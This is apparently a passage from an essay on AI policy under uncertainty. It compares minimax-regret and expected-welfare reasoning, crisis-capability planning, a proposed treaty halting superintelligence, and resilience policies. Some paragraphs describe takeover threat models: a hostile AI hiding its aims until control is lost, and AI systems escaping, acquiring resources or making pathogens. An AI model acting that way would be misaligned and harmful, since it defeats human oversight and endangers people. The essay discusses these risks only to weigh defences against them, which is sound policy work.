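A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), illustrates the testing stage. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The versions differ in their assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the harm from each degree of warming. Rennels and colleagues worked out the best policy for each version, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 versions, making 10,000 combinations. A policy's regret in a given version was the difference between its result and that of the best policy for that version.

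The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The policy that maximises expected welfare, with every version given equal probability, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. Peak warming ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C across all the combinations, but never exceeds 2.6°C under the minimax regret policy.

The difference arises because one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The regulator's two possible mistakes are also unequal, with a possible regret of 243 for one and 21.6 for the other.

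A policy chosen to minimise average regret also reached zero emissions in 2050, so the date doesn't depend only on the worst case. But the models in which warming permanently slows economic growth produced most of the highest regrets, and economists disagree about whether warming has this effect. Rennels and colleagues also had few published estimates of how expensive emissions cuts might be, so they explored uncertainty about damage more fully than uncertainty about cost. This could have made rapid cuts look better than they are. Their policies are also fixed from the start, whereas governments can change course as they learn.

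Nobody could run the same study on AI catastrophe today. Climate researchers have many published models that agree on the basic physics and produce numbers that others can compare with measurements. AI researchers have no comparable set of models for estimating the probability of extinction under a given policy.

Some of them have applied the approach to a narrower question: what governments should be able to do in an AI emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread the disease, as happened with COVID-19. They therefore argue for developing abilities that would be useful in many different crises instead of planning for the most likely one.

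One study rated government abilities against scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, the study varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. The ratings covered whether each ability would help, whether officials could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it and how much harm it might do to others. Different decision rules select different abilities from the same ratings. For example, a "no-regret" rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while a worst-case rule counts only those that are indispensable in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence.

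Most of the rules ranked the abilities similarly, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this holds up, governments could agree on some preparations without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or how cautious to be. But a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright favoured containing AI systems already in use.

In this pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, at most twice each, and they say the specific ranking is tentative. They also acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weights. The principle of insufficient reason has the same flaw. The ranking can help a government decide what to prepare, but not whether to allow a more powerful system.

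### A treaty to halt development

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans will go extinct if anyone uses current techniques to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They propose the strongest form of restriction, a treaty under which countries would neither develop superintelligence nor permit work that brings it materially closer.

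*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for checking whether people who make decisions about AI understand those decisions well enough, and uses the proposal as a test case. The decision-maker has to be able to explain the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system and its surroundings, and the argument about safety.

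The first step is to set out what happens if the decision is wrong. If governments wrongly refuse the treaty, the result is extinction. If they wrongly sign it, they lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay out. Barrett and colleagues also note that both choices appear reversible, since a country can withdraw from a treaty or join it later. However, a country can join later only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

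Barrett and colleagues then divide the argument for catastrophe into four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that its goals won't be compatible with human survival, that it will be able to overpower people, and that the first such failure will be final. Even if all four are true, whether governments should sign a treaty also depends on whether it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and whether countries need to adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues for these last two points much less fully.

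In the regulator's terms, the four claims concern *p*, but whether a treaty is the best remedy depends largely on *q*. A reader who accepts that *p* is as high as 90% would still need to know how effective a treaty would be compared with other measures. With *p* that high, though, restriction would be worthwhile even if it had less than a 1% chance of working.

Barrett and colleagues ask what kind of evidence is possible, but don't give a range for *p* or recommend whether to sign. People can test an existing system directly, at least in part. They can judge a new design of a familiar kind, such as the next model of an aircraft, from its predecessors and established theory. Superintelligence would be unprecedented, so people have to rely on analogies and contested theories, and can check only the quality of the reasoning. The team suspects nobody could answer all the serious objections to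 the book's argument.

Their general advice for such cases is to make decisions that increase understanding, through iterative development or gradual deployment. This is sensible if each step is safe enough to learn from. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the last step is not, so someone who accepts their argument can accept the advice only if they know where to stop.

### Resilience and "no-regret" policies

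Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that don't depend on settling such disputes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that policymakers should prioritise robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They think the best way to do this is to build resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm. In their view, governments should act before anything goes wrong to make shocks less likely to cause harm and any harm less severe.

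They divide resilience policies into four groups:

- **Protecting society's foundations.** Examples are a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond.** This includes technical expertise in government, research on AI's risks and international cooperation.
- **Defences that help whatever AI becomes.** Governments can set up early warning systems, require companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers.
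- **Spreading AI and its oversight more widely.** Governments can promote competition, including through openly released models, and divide authority among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. This is a slight overstatement, since an early warning system costs money even if nobody ever needs it. But the regret is small, and the policies would be useful against many dangers besides AI.

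Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group of policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously anyway while preparing to change course. By their own definition, such policies aren't robust. Suppose releasing open models has a benefit of 10 but raises the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. The expected harm from the added danger is about 4 if the probability was 0.38% and about 30 if it was 3%. The policy is therefore beneficial at one end of the range and harmful at the other, so a regulator needs one of the contested rules to decide. Changing course may also be impossible once others have copied a model.

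They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they argue that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. A single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the approach, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected other defences. They point out that people made computers safer by rewarding anyone who found flaws and fixing software faster, without restricting access to the internet. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. In effect, they think *q* is low for restrictions on AI models and higher for defences elsewhere.

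By November 2026 they had given this position a more general form. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and classify views on AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. They think many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore the obstacles, while others recognise them but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. They want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously, a position they consider neglected.

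They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but regard aligning AI models with human goals as only one defence among many. They write that resilience is "the most neglected component today" and must become central.

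This makes their recommendations less dependent on AI being a slow-moving technology, so someone who expects rapid progress in AI capabilities can now accept much of their programme. The programme still depends on institutions having enough time to adapt, and people who fear superintelligence disagree with them about this, among other points.

### Catastrophes that allow no recovery

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson, describe resilience as improving society's capacity "to respond to and recover from AI risks". People can recover from a cyberattack or even a terrible epidemic, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of power to AI systems.

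This problem would be worse if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. In Barrett and colleagues' summary, they argue that there is "no iteration on extinction" and that a hostile system would conceal its aims until people had already lost control. Their argument isn't directed at resilience policies, but if it is correct, early warning systems would give no warning and there would be no second chance to use the lessons.

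The objection doesn't apply to many resilience policies, because they work before a catastrophe is complete. Screening DNA orders could stop a terrorist or an AI system from making a pathogen. Secure software would make it harder for an AI system to escape or acquire resources. If a set of such defences costs 5 and prevents a third of the danger, the reduction in danger is worth about 13 when the probability of catastrophe is 0.38% and about 101 when it is 3%. The defences would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.15%, so the regulator can adopt them without choosing a point in the range.

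The defences might work less well when the danger is greater, because those that stop a human attacker may not stop a system much more capable than the people who designed them. If they prevented a third of the danger at a probability of 0.38% but none at 3%, the regulator would gain about 8 in the first case and lose 5 in the second. Minimax regret would still favour them because they cost so little.

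Even with defences that work throughout the range, the regulator may not know whether to allow the system. If the defences cost 5 and always prevent a third of the danger, they raise the break-even probability from 0.59% to about 0.82%, which is inside the range. The system is safer, but the regulator must still decide how much weight to give the possibility that the danger is closer to 3%.
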